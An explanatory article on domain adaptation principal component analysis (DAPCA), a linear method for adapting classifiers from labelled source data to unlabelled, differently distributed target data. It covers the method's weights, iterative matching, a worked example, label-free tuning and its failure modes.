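# Domain adaptation PCA (DAPCA), a linear method by Mirkes, Gorban and colleagues for data that differ from the training data

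## The problem: labelled training data and unlabelled data that differ from them

Domain adaptation principal component analysis (DAPCA) prepares data for a classifier that has to work on data unlike its training data. It takes one dataset with class labels and one without, and computes a few new features in which the two datasets look alike but the classes stay apart. The classifier then trains on those features. *Domain Adaptation Principal Component Analysis* (2022) describes the method in full. It was written by Evgeny Mirkes, Jonathan Bac, Aziz Fouché, Sergey Stasenko, Andrei Zinovyev and Alexander Gorban, of the University of Leicester, the Institut Curie in Paris and Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod.

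Mirkes, Gorban and colleagues posted a preprint in August 2022. The journal *Entropy* published the paper online on 24 December 2022, in volume 25, issue 1, dated 2023, so citations may give either year. In the subtitle, "out-of-distribution" (not "out-of-domain") means that the unlabelled data follow a different probability distribution from the labelled data.

### When the working data differ from the training data

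Most machine learning assumes that the examples a classifier learns from and the examples it later works on come from the same probability distribution. Accuracy on held-back training examples is then a fair estimate of accuracy in use, but it may not be if the distributions differ.

Suppose a laboratory uses a single measurement to detect a disease. Its healthy samples read between 0 and 4 and its diseased samples between 6 and 10, so a classifier that cuts at 5 makes no mistakes. A second laboratory's instrument reads 3 units too high, so its healthy samples read between 3 and 7 and its diseased samples between 9 and 13. If the healthy samples are spread evenly, the cut at 5 now misclassifies about half of them. The classes are still equally far apart, and a cut at 8 would separate them perfectly. But the second laboratory has no labels, so nobody can see the errors, and the classifier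 still scores 100% on the first laboratory's data.

Real data behave in much the same way. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) cite theory and experiments in which test error generally rises in proportion to the difference between the training and test distributions. They also cite a deep network whose image features were still vulnerable to such differences after training on 1.2 million pictures, which suggests that more training data of the same kind does not solve the problem.

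A classifier learns from labelled data, called the source domain, and must then work on unlabelled data with a different distribution, called the target domain. Strictly, a domain is a distribution, but the literature also uses the word for a dataset sampled from it. The difference between the source and target distributions is called a distribution shift. Domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to build a classifier that works on the target. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, give the examples of someone who has labelled film reviews but needs to classify book reviews, and of an image classifier trained on synthetic images and then used on real ones. A change of camera can also cause a shift. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2014), in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation*, expect a classifier trained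 on DSLR photographs to fail on webcam images unless it is adapted.

Mirkes and colleagues treat the target as a distorted version of the source. They list four characteristic distortions, illustrated by the examples below, but don't claim that the list is complete.

- Class balance. Half of the source patients have a disease, but only one in ten of the target patients does. A classifier that has learned to expect even odds will raise too many alarms.
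- Shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which stand for systematic measurement bias. A thermometer reads two degrees high (a shift), a second one reports Fahrenheit instead of Celsius (a shift and a change of scale), or someone mounts a motion sensor at an angle, so that each of its axes picks up a mixture of the old ones (a rotation).
- Noise in some parts of the data, which moves those points towards the centre of the cloud, some further than others. In a long questionnaire, people who tire and tick boxes at random end up with middling total scores, and those who tire early end up nearest the middle.
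- Sparsity, meaning the pattern of zeros in the data table. Instruments that count gene transcripts in single cells record many zeros. As *Eleven grand challenges in single-cell data science* explains, how many depends partly on the platform and on the depth of sequencing, so the same tissue can give a fuller table in one laboratory than in another.

All four leave the relation between the data and the labels unchanged, but a shift can change that too. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for the plot of a thriller and a complaint about the steering of a car. A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which Ganin and colleagues restate, bounds a classifier's error on the target by the sum of its error on the source, a measure of how far apart the domains are, terms that depend on sample size, and a remainder β. This remainder is at least as large as the smallest combined error that any single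 classifier in the chosen family can reach on the two domains. If no classifier in the family does well on both, β is large and the bound does not guarantee a low error on the target, however well the two point clouds overlap. Unlabelled target data cannot show whether this has happened, so domain adaptation has to assume that it has not.

The distance between domains can be measured without target labels. One trains a classifier to tell source points from target points, notes its error rate ε, and computes 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than a coin toss (ε = 0.5) and 2 if it makes no errors. Mirkes and colleagues want features on which the best classifier for the labels does well and the best classifier for the domains does badly. The second condition is not enough by itself, because mapping every point to the same spot would satisfy it but would also make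 the classes indistinguishable.

### Principal component analysis, and what it cannot see

DAPCA searches for such features among linear ones, which are weighted sums of the original measurements. It modifies principal component analysis (PCA), an old and very common technique. A dataset with a thousand measurements per item is a cloud of points in a thousand-dimensional space. PCA projects the cloud onto a few directions, much as a lamp casts the shadow of a solid object onto a wall, and chooses the directions along which the projected points spread most.

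There are three equivalent ways to define that choice. Karl Pearson, in 1901, looked for the line or plane closest to the points, in the sense of the smallest mean squared distance. Textbooks usually ask for the plane on which the projections have the greatest variance. The two agree because of Pythagoras: a point's squared distance from the centre of the cloud is fixed, and it splits into a part along the plane and a part perpendicular to it, so making one small makes the other large. DAPCA builds on the remaining definition, which maximises the summed squared distances between the projections of all pairs of points:

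H = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖P(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are data points, P is the projection onto the candidate plane, and the ½ corrects for the double sum counting every pair twice. For N points on a line, H equals N times the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, so maximising variance also maximises H. The best directions can be found without a search. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of measurements varies together) with the largest eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. The pairwise form is useful because different pairs can be given different weights, as DAPCA does.

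H does not depend on the classes. For example, four samples might have two measurements each: (0, 0) and (10, 0) from class A, and (0, 2) and (10, 2) from class B. The first measurement depends only on which of two machines processed the sample, and the second only on the class. Along the first axis, four of the six pairs are 10 apart, so H is 4 × 10² = 400. Along the second, four pairs are 2 apart, so H is 4 × 2² = 16. PCA therefore picks the first axis, which separates the machines, but the classes can no longer be told apart because each sample from class A has the same coordinate as one from class B.

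Technical differences can be the largest source of variation in real data. Jacob, Witteveen and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling technical variation amongst 6693 patient microarrays of the randomized MINDACT trial*, ran PCA on gene activity in 6,688 breast tumour samples, with 35,611 measurements for each. The first component accounted for 12% of the total variance, and its values shifted with the processing date. Most of these shifts came from how well the chemical labelling of the RNA had worked, whether a robot had done it, and which buffer and reference sample the laboratory was using. The oestrogen receptor signal, which marks one of the main divisions between breast cancers, correlated strongly with the second component (−0.85) and only weakly with the first (0.2). Single-cell data can be similar. In the 888 cells of *Characterizing and inferring quantitative cell cycle phase in single-cell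 RNA-seq data analysis*, the main source of variation was the proportion of genes that the sequencing detected in each cell.

Mirkes and colleagues note that many analysts deal with this by discarding the leading components, sometimes more than ten of them. This can also remove biological signal. In the breast cancer data, the third component also varied with the labelling robot, but it had a correlation of −0.5 with the signal for claudin, another biological marker the researchers wanted to keep.

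### Earlier methods and the gap

Several earlier methods addressed the difference between domains directly. *Domain Adaptation via Transfer Component Analysis*, by Pan, Tsang and colleagues, introduced transfer component analysis, which looks for projections that bring the two distributions close together. It measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the averages of the two datasets after both are mapped into a richer set of features.

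Subspace alignment runs PCA separately on the source and target data, then applies a linear map that brings the source's leading axes as close as possible to the target's. The basic version ignores the source labels, but Fernando and colleagues later added variants that use them.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) gives the source data the covariance of the target. Sun and colleagues first "whiten" the source, which removes the correlations between its features, and then "re-colour" it with the target's correlations. This takes four lines of MATLAB code. CORAL does not reduce the number of dimensions. It also matches only second-order statistics, a limit that Sun and colleagues acknowledge in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016), so it can treat two clouds of quite different shape as aligned.

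The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues is trained to produce features from which one classifier can predict the label well but another cannot identify the domain. This approach follows the theorem closely and uses the source labels from the start. Mirkes and colleagues object that adversarial training is computationally heavy and needs a lot of data.

Mirkes, Gorban and colleagues argued that domain adaptation lacked a standard linear method that is deterministic, needs little computation and uses the source labels. Elsewhere in machine learning, the simple linear method came first and the neural network generalised it. Linear regression preceded the multilayer perceptron, and PCA preceded the autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs them) by most of a century.

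The claim is somewhat too broad. In their table of linear methods, Mirkes, Gorban and colleagues give DAPCA the same three marks as a method from *Aggregating Randomized Clustering-Promoting Invariant Projections for Domain Adaptation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2019): both solve an optimisation problem, reduce the number of dimensions and use class labels in the source. The 2019 method also assigns provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, to the target points, but it does this by majority vote over randomised projections, so it does not fill the gap for a deterministic method.

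Mirkes and colleagues do not cite scatter component analysis, which has nearly the same aims as DAPCA. *Scatter Component Analysis* (Ghifary, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for finding a representation that separates points with different labels, keeps points with the same label together, spreads out the data as a whole and reduces the mismatch between domains. The method also has an exact solution through eigenvectors. It is formulated with kernels, which allow non-linear features, but a linear version is a special case. DAPCA therefore seems new in a narrower sense than Mirkes and colleagues suggest when they describe a missing baseline. It pulls each target point towards similar source points, whereas scatter component analysis compares the domains as wholes.

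### Origin in work on correcting AI errors

The idea first appeared in *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021), where Gorban, Grechuk, Mirkes, Stasenko and Ivan Tyukin looked for a quick way to correct the mistakes of AI systems already in use. They start from the premise that "all AI systems sometimes make errors and will make errors in the future." They argue that the universal cause is uncertainty in the training data and the training process, since no dataset covers every possible situation. Retraining a large system after each mistake is expensive and may introduce new ones. They proposed "correctors", small external devices that recognise situations with a high risk of error and substitute a different decision, leaving the original system unchanged.

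Learning theory usually assumes that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every point comes from the same distribution and none influences another. In the same paper, Gorban and his co-authors argue that the real world is not a good i.i.d. sample, and that the existence of one stable distribution in real life is "a very strong hypothesis". They conclude that one cannot rely on a statistical estimate of how often a system will err. Domain adaptation addresses the same concern but departs less from the usual theory, because it still assumes that the source and target each have a distribution and that the available samples represent them.

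The paper's appendix on preprocessing describes DAPCA briefly, after supervised variants of PCA and transfer component analysis. Gorban and colleagues call it "typical" for new data to differ from the training data and lack labels. They give the rules for weighting pairs of points, and an iterative version for cases where irrelevant features distort the search for similar source points. They wanted to prepare a feature space in which samples form dense clumps, the kind of structure their correctors exploit. The appendix contains no test of DAPCA. The 2022 paper added experiments, public code in MATLAB and Python, and weights that allow for classes of unequal size.

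## How DAPCA finds its projection, step by step

Ordinary PCA counts every pair of points equally. DAPCA multiplies each pair's squared distance by a weight W_ij and looks for the projection P that maximises

H = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ W_ij ‖P(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

The sum runs over the source and target points together. If W_ij is positive, H rises as the projections of points i and j move apart, which Mirkes and colleagues call repulsion. If W_ij is negative, H rises as the projections come together, which they call attraction. The data points stay where they are, and only the projection changes.

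Koren and Carmel, in *Robust Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2004), used pair weights partly to protect PCA from outliers. PCA sums squared distances, so a few remote points can dominate the total. In one synthetic dataset, two outliers tilted the first principal axis so far that it hid almost all the structure of the other 50 points. Weighting each pair by one over the distance between its points largely fixed this. DAPCA uses the same mathematics, but its weights depend on class and domain.

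### Solving for the projection

Suppose first that the projection has a single direction, a vector e of length 1. H then equals eᵀQe, where

Q = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ W_ij (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ

Q is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per feature, and it contains everything about the data and the weights that affects H. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular to one another, so any direction e is a mixture of them, with coefficients c₁, c₂, … whose squares add up to 1. Substituting this mixture gives

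H = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next largest, and so on. H is thus a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when e is u₁.

With q perpendicular directions, the squared coefficients add up to q, and the total for any one eigenvector is at most 1. The best choice is therefore the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Koren and Carmel prove this for any symmetric matrix, so it holds with DAPCA's negative weights too, although their own weighted PCA used only non-negative ones.

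Negative weights can give Q negative eigenvalues, whereas in ordinary PCA each eigenvalue is a variance and cannot be below zero. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the weighted distances between points that belong together add up to more than those between points that belong apart. Adding this direction as a component would approximate the original data more closely but lower H, so the standard practice is to drop it. This sets an upper limit on the number of components. Gorban and colleagues suggest that trying several numbers within that limit may work better than using a formal criterion, because the components have to suit the task as well as approximate the data.

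### Building the weights

The source points need weights that separate the classes. The simplest form of supervised PCA gives a weight of 1 to each pair of points from different classes and −α to each pair from the same class, for some positive α. This works badly if one class is much larger than the other. Mirkes and colleagues give the example of two classes with 90% and 10% of the points. With 1,000 points, the double sum contains 809,100 terms for pairs within the large class, 180,000 for pairs between the classes and only 9,900 for pairs within the small class. Maximising H then mostly means making the large class compact. Changing α cannot correct this imbalance, because it scales the attraction within both classes by the same factor.

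Dividing each weight by the number of terms of its kind fixes this. Two points from different classes p and r get the weight 1/(2N_pN_r), and two points from the same class r get −α/(N_r(N_r − 1)), where N_p and N_r are the class sizes. Each class, and each pair of classes, then contributes a mean squared distance, however many points it contains. The same α still has less effect when there are many classes, because two classes give one repulsion term and two attraction terms, while ten classes give 45 repulsion terms and 10 attraction terms.

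Users can also make some classes repel each other more strongly than others. If the labels are stages of a disease, for example, it makes sense to push stage 1 further from stage 4 than from stage 2. The software accepts one repulsion strength for all pairs of classes, a position for each class on a scale, or a table with a strength for each pair.

The next term spreads out the target. Every pair of target points gets the weight β/(N_Y(N_Y − 1)), where N_Y is the number of target points and β is positive. The target has no labels, so all its pairs repel equally, as in ordinary PCA. If source–target pairs have zero weight, the result is a form of semi-supervised PCA, which uses both datasets but does nothing to bring them together, however far apart they are.

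One way to close the gap is to penalise the distance between the source and target means, which Mirkes and colleagues describe as supervised transfer component analysis. This takes little computation, but two datasets can have the same mean and still be distributed quite differently. DAPCA instead links each target point to its k nearest source points, regardless of their labels, and gives each link the weight −γ/(kN_Y), with γ positive. A source point may be linked to many target points or to none.

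| Pair of points | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source, different classes p and r | 1/(2N_pN_r) | repulsion |
| Source, same class r | −α/(N_r(N_r − 1)) | attraction |
| Target and target | β/(N_Y(N_Y − 1)) | repulsion |
| Target and one of its k nearest source points | −γ/(kN_Y) | attraction |
| Any other source–target pair | 0 | none |

For two source classes, A and B, the whole objective comes down to

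H = ½(D − αS_A − αS_B + βT) − γM

Here D is the mean squared distance between projected points of different source classes, S_A and S_B are the mean squared distances within the two source classes, T is the mean squared distance within the target, and M is the mean squared length of the links. M has no ½ in front of it because the double sum counts each link twice, while the weight divides by the number of links only once. So when the settings are equal, the links count twice as much as the other terms.

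Equation 15 in the published paper has a sign error, so a DAPCA program that follows it will push the target away from the source. Mirkes and colleagues print the link weight as γ/(kN_Y), but it should be negative, because they call γ an attraction coefficient and define attraction as a negative weight. Gorban and colleagues correctly gave the weight as −γ < 0 in the 2021 outline. A negative γ would not account for the printed sign, because the tests in the 2022 paper use positive values such as 100.

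### The loop, and why it stops

The links depend on which source points are nearest, and the distribution shift distorts exactly those distances. If an instrument reads too high, a healthy sample from the second laboratory may lie closest to a diseased one from the first. Good links require a projection that removes the shift, but finding that projection requires good links. Mirkes and colleagues call this a "chicken or egg" problem and approach it by repetition:

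1. Find the k nearest source points for each target point, using all the original features or some other starting representation, such as a few ordinary principal components.
2. Compute the weights and Q, and take the leading q eigenvectors as the projection.
3. Find the k nearest source points again, this time measuring distances in the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the matches stop changing, or stop after a set number of rounds.

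Matching in the projection also helps when there are many features. In very high dimensions, most distances are close to the median, so the nearest point may be hardly nearer than the rest. Projecting onto a few relevant directions can make the differences in distance clearer.

The loop must end, for much the same reason that k-means clustering does. With the matches fixed, step 2 finds the projection with the highest possible H, so it cannot lower H. With the projection fixed, step 3 can change only M, the mean squared length of the links. Choosing the nearest source points makes M as small as possible, and M enters H with a minus sign, so step 3 cannot lower H either. (With the plus sign of equation 15 it could, and the argument would collapse.)

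The loop must stop if the program keeps the old matches whenever new ones would only tie with them. H then rises every time the matches change, so no set of matches can recur, and there are only finitely many ways to match the points. This reasoning applies when q stays fixed, because dropping a component with a positive eigenvalue between rounds would lower H.

The number of possible sets of matches is finite, but too large to guarantee that the loop finishes quickly. With 1,000 source points, 1,000 target points and k = 1, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Mirkes and colleagues report that in practice the loop can typically finish in fewer than ten rounds, and that stopping early can still give useful features.

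Convergence guarantees only that the loop stops at a projection and a set of matches that neither step can improve. A quite different combination may have a higher H, and the starting matches can determine which combination the loop reaches. Even the highest possible H may not give correct labels, because the formula doesn't use the target's true labels.

### Memory and computing time

A table of weights for 100,000 points has ten billion entries and takes up at least 40 GB, so Mirkes and colleagues avoid storing it. All pairs between two given source classes have the same weight, so the program can add up the points in each class and work with these sums instead of the individual pairs. The same applies to pairs within a class and within the target. Only the links have to be handled individually, and there are k of them per target point. They are the only part of Q that changes from round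 to round, so the program computes the rest once.

Finding the eigenvectors takes little computation if there are few features, because the size of Q does not depend on the number of points. Mirkes and colleagues' estimate of the running time for supervised PCA still includes a term that grows with the square of the number of points. This estimate seems too high, because combining two class sums takes about d² multiplications for d features, regardless of the size of the classes.

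### A worked example with eight points

The following example is invented, not taken from Mirkes and colleagues' tests. It has two features and is small enough to check by hand.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 4), (3, 5) |
| Target (labels hidden) | (0, 6), (0, 7) | (3, 6), (3, 7) |

The first coordinate identifies the class in both domains. The second is higher in the target domain, by 6 in class A and 2 in class B. This example uses α = β = γ = k = 1 and keeps one component. The weights are 1/8 for each pair from different source classes, −1/2 for the pair within each source class, 1/12 for each pair of target points and −1/4 for each link.

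Suppose the loop starts by matching in the full space. The source point (3, 5) is the nearest to all four target points, including the two that truly belong to A: (0, 6) is about 3.2 away from it, but 5 away from the closest A point. With these links,

Q = [3, 8.25; 8.25, 5.08]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The largest eigenvalue is 12.36, and its eigenvector is (0.66, 0.75). Along that direction, the two target A points turn out to be nearer to (3, 4) than to (3, 5). Changing their links raises H to 12.72, and solving again turns the direction to (0.71, 0.71) and raises H to 12.79. The matches then stay the same, so the loop stops.

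On this axis, the source A points lie at 0 and 0.71, and the source B points lie at 4.95 and 5.66. The target A points lie at 4.25 and 4.96, near the source B points, so a classifier trained on the projected source data would misclassify both.

Now suppose the loop starts by matching along the horizontal axis. Each target point has the same position on that axis as both source points of its class, so the two are tied for the closest match, but either choice leads to the same result. The loop ends at the direction (0.95, 0.31), where H is 9.46. Along this direction, the source A points lie at 0 and 0.31, the source B points at 4.09 and 4.40, the target A points at 1.86 and 2.17, and the target B points at 4.71 and 5.02. A cut at 2.20, halfway between the means of the source classes, classifies all four target points correctly, though the target A point at 2.17 is only just below it.

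| | First match in the full space | First match along the horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Final direction | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.95, 0.31) |
| D, between source classes | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| S_A and S_B, within each source class | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| T, within the target | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| M, along the links | 0.75 | 1.59 |
| H | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| Target points classified correctly | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The second eigenvalue of Q is negative in both cases, so one component is also as many as the eigenvalue rule allows.

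The wrong projection scores higher mainly because it separates the source classes more widely. The classes differ in both the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and a diagonal direction uses both differences. Its links between target and source points are also shorter than those of the correct projection, but half of them connect a target point to a source point of the wrong class.

A more thorough search would not have helped, because no direction has an H above 12.8 with these settings. The horizontal axis, on which the two domains match perfectly class by class, reaches only 7.5. If γ is 10 instead of 1, the correct projection scores higher than the wrong one, at about 7.7 against 6.0, but the loop that starts from matches in the full space still stops at the wrong one.

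## Choosing the settings and checking the result without target labels

The worked example set every strength to 1, but with real data the user has to choose α (attraction within source classes), β (repulsion within the target) and γ (attraction along the links), all relative to a repulsion of 1 between source classes. The user also chooses the number of components, a limit on the number of rounds, the starting projection for matching, and k. Mirkes and colleagues consider α, γ and k the most important. Their example code, which runs on artificial data with three features, uses the values below.

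| Setting | Example value | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | Source classes stay wide and may overlap | Classes become compact, but their centres may coincide |
| β | 1 | Target points may bunch together | The result approaches ordinary PCA on the target |
| γ | 200 | The domains stay apart | The classes merge, and few or no components remain |
| k | 1 | A single odd source point can decide a link | Links reach into the wrong classes |
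| Components | 2 | Differences between classes drop out | The distribution shift comes back in |
| Rounds | at most 10 | The loop stops before the matches settle | Only computing time suffers |

How large α should be depends on the number of classes. With two classes, D is the squared distance between the class means plus the variances v_A and v_B, while S_A and S_B are roughly twice those variances. Therefore

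D − αS_A − αS_B ≈ (distance between class means)² + (1 − 2α)(v_A + v_B)

Supervised PCA is supposed to reduce spread within the classes, but with n classes, H increases with that spread if α is below (n − 1)/2. This threshold is ½ for two classes, so α = 1 makes them more compact. For ten classes the threshold is 4.5, so H still increases with the spread within them when α = 1.

A γ of 200 can be reasonable with an α of 1 because the links run to the nearest source points, so their mean squared length M is usually much smaller than D. As γ keeps growing, the projection shortens the links but separates the classes less well. Unless all the links have zero length in some direction, every eigenvalue eventually becomes negative and the eigenvalue rule leaves no components. Before that, accuracy on held-out source data should fall, which the user can see without target labels. *XPASS-Vis* (2026),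 which introduces a dataset for predicting individual people's taste in images, similarly requires that adaptation not substantially degrade learning on the source when it tunes other adaptation methods.

The size of the smallest source class limits k. If a rare class has three source points and k is 5, every target point of that class has at least two links to the wrong class. If k equals the number of source points, every target point is linked to every source point. M then penalises the gap between the domain means and the total spread of both domains, including the spread that separates the classes.

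The example code starts by matching points along the first two principal axes of the target, not in the full space. This can remove noise from the matching, but it's a poor start if the largest variation in the target is technical. In the eight-point example, the outcome depended on the start and the wrong run had the higher H, so it makes sense to try several starts and compare the predicted labels. If the labels for a group of target points differ between starts, they are doubtful.

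### Direct and reverse validation

Direct validation needs true labels for some of the target. The user adapts without them, predicts labels for those points and counts the correct ones. Mirkes and colleagues measure the result by balanced accuracy, because the classes may differ greatly in size:

BA = (1/n) Σᵣ cᵣ/Nᵣ

Here n is the number of classes, Nᵣ is the number of labelled target points in class r, and cᵣ is how many of those the classifier classifies correctly. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of 100% for the healthy and 0% for the sick.

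Even a few hundred target labels can help. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) cites a study in which researchers labelled 300 target samples by hand to choose their settings. With 150 samples in each of two classes and a true accuracy of 80% in both, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points. This is precise enough to reject a bad setting but not to rank several good ones. The chosen setting's accuracy on the labels used to select it is biased upward, so a fair estimate needs further labels.

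Reverse validation needs no target labels. It passes labels from the source to the target and back:

1. Split the source into a training part and a test part.
2. Run DAPCA with the training part as the source and the whole unlabelled dataset as the target. Train a classifier on the projected training part and predict a label for every target point.
3. Swap the roles. The target, with its predicted labels, becomes the source, and the test part, with its labels hidden, becomes the target. Run DAPCA again, train a new classifier and predict labels for the test part.
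4. Compare these predictions with the true labels of the test part. The balanced accuracy of this comparison is the self-consistency.

The user repeats this for each combination of settings and keeps the combination with the highest score. Mistakes in step 2 become wrong training labels in step 3, which should lower the final score. Mirkes and colleagues expect accuracy on the target to rise with self-consistency, but note that no theorem guarantees it.

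### The three-dimensional test

Mirkes and colleagues tried this on artificial data whose target labels they knew. The source had three features and two well-separated classes, one twice as large as the other. Each class was a sample from a normal distribution, and both varied most along the same axis, so the first principal component did not separate them.

Mirkes and colleagues made the target a distorted version of the source. They shifted both classes along one coordinate, by different amounts, and changed the variance of one class by a factor of 2 (they don't say whether it increased or decreased). They also changed the class balance by giving one class a fifth as many points in the target as in the source.

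Each method produced two components. Ordinary PCA and supervised PCA both left the domains misaligned, although supervised PCA separated the source classes better. DAPCA with α = 1 and γ = 100 aligned the domains and kept the source classes apart. It took about ten rounds, so the example code's limit of ten leaves little margin. The result was stable over a wide range of α and γ, and changing k made little difference.

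Mirkes and colleagues then used the DAPCA features to train a support vector classifier, a method for finding the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Across a range of values for α and γ, self-consistency and balanced accuracy on the target had a correlation of about 0.75. Settings with high self-consistency also had high accuracy, but so did some with low self-consistency. Reverse validation could therefore find a good setting in this test, but would also have rejected some good ones.

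On the same data, Mirkes and colleagues compared DAPCA with other linear methods, including transfer component analysis, subspace alignment and CORAL. They scored CORAL twice, once with all three features and once after reducing its output with PCA. DAPCA was the only method that aligned both classes well. However, the data suited DAPCA. They had designed the data so that the first principal component would not separate the classes in either domain, which puts methods that ignore the source labels at a disadvantage. The shift also ran along a single coordinate, and reducing three dimensions to two can remove exactly one direction. The comparison shows that DAPCA can solve some problems the other methods cannot, but not how common such problems are.

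### How well tuning without labels works elsewhere

Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024), in *SKADA-Bench*, ran a much larger test of label-free tuning. They used four simulated and eight real datasets to compare 20 methods that do not train neural networks. DAPCA was not one of them. One of their tuning scores, circular validation, is essentially the same as reverse validation. It was the best score for 10 of the 20 methods.

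| Score used for tuning | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| True target labels (for comparison) | 0.98 |
| Circular validation | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on source data, reweighted to resemble the target | 0.56 |
| MixVal, which tests predictions on mixtures of target points | 0.34 |
| Three others, including the uncertainty of the predictions | 0.06 or less |

The correlation of 0.71 is close to Mirkes and colleagues' 0.75, but the agreement is less reassuring because Lalou and colleagues pooled different methods and datasets. An easy dataset tends to raise both the score and the accuracy, so the correlation may be lower among settings for one method on one dataset, which is what a user needs. Lalou and colleagues also found that target accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100% when the circular validation score was near 1. A high score is therefore not always a good sign, although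 it was in the three-dimensional test.

Some methods lost up to 10% in accuracy when Lalou and colleagues tuned them without target labels. The safest on average were simple linear methods, including CORAL, subspace alignment and plain PCA on the combined data. This is encouraging for linear adaptation in general, but DAPCA has more settings to get wrong than most of these methods. Mirkes and colleagues also concede that simpler linear methods may do about as well on easy problems and be more convenient.

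Results for neural networks in medical imaging are similar. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 models and tested 13 ways of choosing among them without labels, though not reverse validation. At least one model was usually good, but the chosen model was on average 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the best available. This figure understates the gap, because the researchers used target labels to find the best selection method for each task. Labelling a few target cases reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

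Combining several selection methods also helps. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used each selection method to pick candidate models, averaged the candidates' predictions and chose the model that agreed most with the average. Over seven tasks, this reduced the gap to 6.4 points, from 9.3 for the best single selection method. A DAPCA user could compare settings and starting projections in the same way, but runs that make the same mistake will also agree with each other.

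Source data alone seem to be a weaker guide. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) studied a related problem with several labelled source domains and no target data during training. A selection rule that favoured settings with steady performance across the source domains gained 0.097 percentage points over ordinary validation on the pooled source data. The 95% interval ran from −0.685 to +0.960, so the gain could easily be zero.

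Published accuracies often don't show how well a method performs when its settings must be chosen without target labels. *Decision Boundary Optimization-Informed Domain Adaptation* (2025) states that optimal settings cannot be found without these labels, but follows several earlier papers in reporting results for the best settings from an empirical search. Users without target labels can expect lower accuracy.

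### How DAPCA fails, and what each failure looks like

Links to the wrong class can persist from one iteration to the next, because DAPCA shortens whatever links it has. Reverse validation sometimes detects this. In the eight-point example, the wrong projection gives all four target points the label B. A classifier trained on those labels can only predict B for the source points, so the self-consistency is 50%. Another warning sign is a class that almost disappears from the predictions, though the class balance may really have changed.

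Reverse validation cannot detect a complete swap of the classes. Suppose a motion sensor reads +1 for one activity and −1 for another, and the target sensor is mounted upside down. Every target point then links to source points of the opposite class and gets the wrong label. Using these labels to predict the source labels swaps the classes again and restores the correct source labels, so the self-consistency is 100% even though the accuracy on the target is zero.

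One of the simulations by Lalou and colleagues came close to this. They flipped the target along a diagonal, and a classifier trained on the source without adaptation got 19% of the target labels right, far worse than guessing between two classes. Subspace alignment, tuned with circular validation, got 11%. The best of the 20 methods, transfer component analysis, reached 62%, and a classifier trained on target labels reached 98%. The problem had a linear solution because the two domains match when projected onto the diagonal.

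No such solution exists if the shift runs along the only direction that separates the classes. DAPCA applies the same projection to both domains, so it can remove a shift only by discarding its direction, which here also removes the difference between the classes. The two laboratories whose readings differ by 3 units are the simplest case, because there is only one measurement to keep or discard. Subtracting each laboratory's own average would fix the problem if both had the same proportion of diseased samples. Increasing γ reveals this failure, because the domains begin to overlap only when accuracy on the source collapses.

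If a class exists only in the target data, DAPCA still gives each of its points k links, and the classifier still assigns each point one of the known labels. Unusually long links, or a cluster of target points that remains far from every source class, may indicate such a class.

A class that exists only in the source does less harm, because DAPCA can leave its points without links, but it does distort reverse validation. If no target point is given that label, a classifier trained on the target labels cannot predict it, and with n classes the self-consistency cannot exceed (n − 1)/n. With two classes the limit is 50%, so a good setting can get a low score even if every target label is correct.

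### Why similar-looking domains are not enough

A user might hope to do without labels by checking only that the projected domains overlap. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, in its 2010 form, shows what this leaves out. Apart from terms for sample size,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + J

Here d is the distance between the domains, and J corresponds to the remainder β in Ganin and colleagues' version, which is the smallest combined error of any single classifier on both domains. This β is different from DAPCA's β. DAPCA tries to make the first two terms small but cannot measure J.

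For the upside-down sensor, with both activities equally common, the source error and d are both zero. Any classifier that is right about a reading in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so J is 1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%, and the actual target error is 100%.

A change in class balance can have a similar effect. In the earlier example, half of the source patients have the disease, but only one in ten of the target patients do. If a projection gave both domains exactly the same distribution, a classifier that made no mistakes on the source would label half of the target patients as diseased, and at least 40% of its target labels would be wrong. Perfect overlap is therefore the wrong goal when the class balance may have changed. DAPCA should be less exposed to this problem than methods that match whole distributions, because it does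 not require every source point to have a counterpart.

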